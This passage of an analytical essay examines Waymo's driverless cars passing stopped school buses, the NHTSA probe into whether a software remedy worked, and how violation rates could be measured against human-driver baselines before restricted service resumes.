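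In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. An incomplete update leaves the same remaining fault in every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the lack of citations reflects how the cars now drive, later changes succeeded where the first update had not.

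The January pass caused no crash, so it does not appear in Waymo's injury figures. Investigators could reconstruct it because the bus had cameras. A fleet can have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and still repeatedly endanger children at bus stops.

A count of 24 violations is also hard to judge without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Here the group is children getting on or off, the exposure measure is encounters with a stopped bus, and the threshold is passing while the stop sign is out. The same cameras record human drivers, so their footage can provide the baseline. If the cars had passed one stopped bus in 50 before the update, a made-up figure, 150 encounters in a row without a violation would have been enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo could have collected that evidence with a person in the driver's seat.

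Until Waymo had done so, keeping its driverless cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day would have delayed passengers somewhat and protected the children. Waymo has accepted such limits in other cases. After its cars drove into standing water, it restricted them in bad weather while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving during its closed-lane recalls, and that the remedy for the latest recall was unfinished when the company announced that recall in November 2026. Before freeway service resumes, the regulator should ask how many closed lanes cars with the new software have encountered and how many they have entered.
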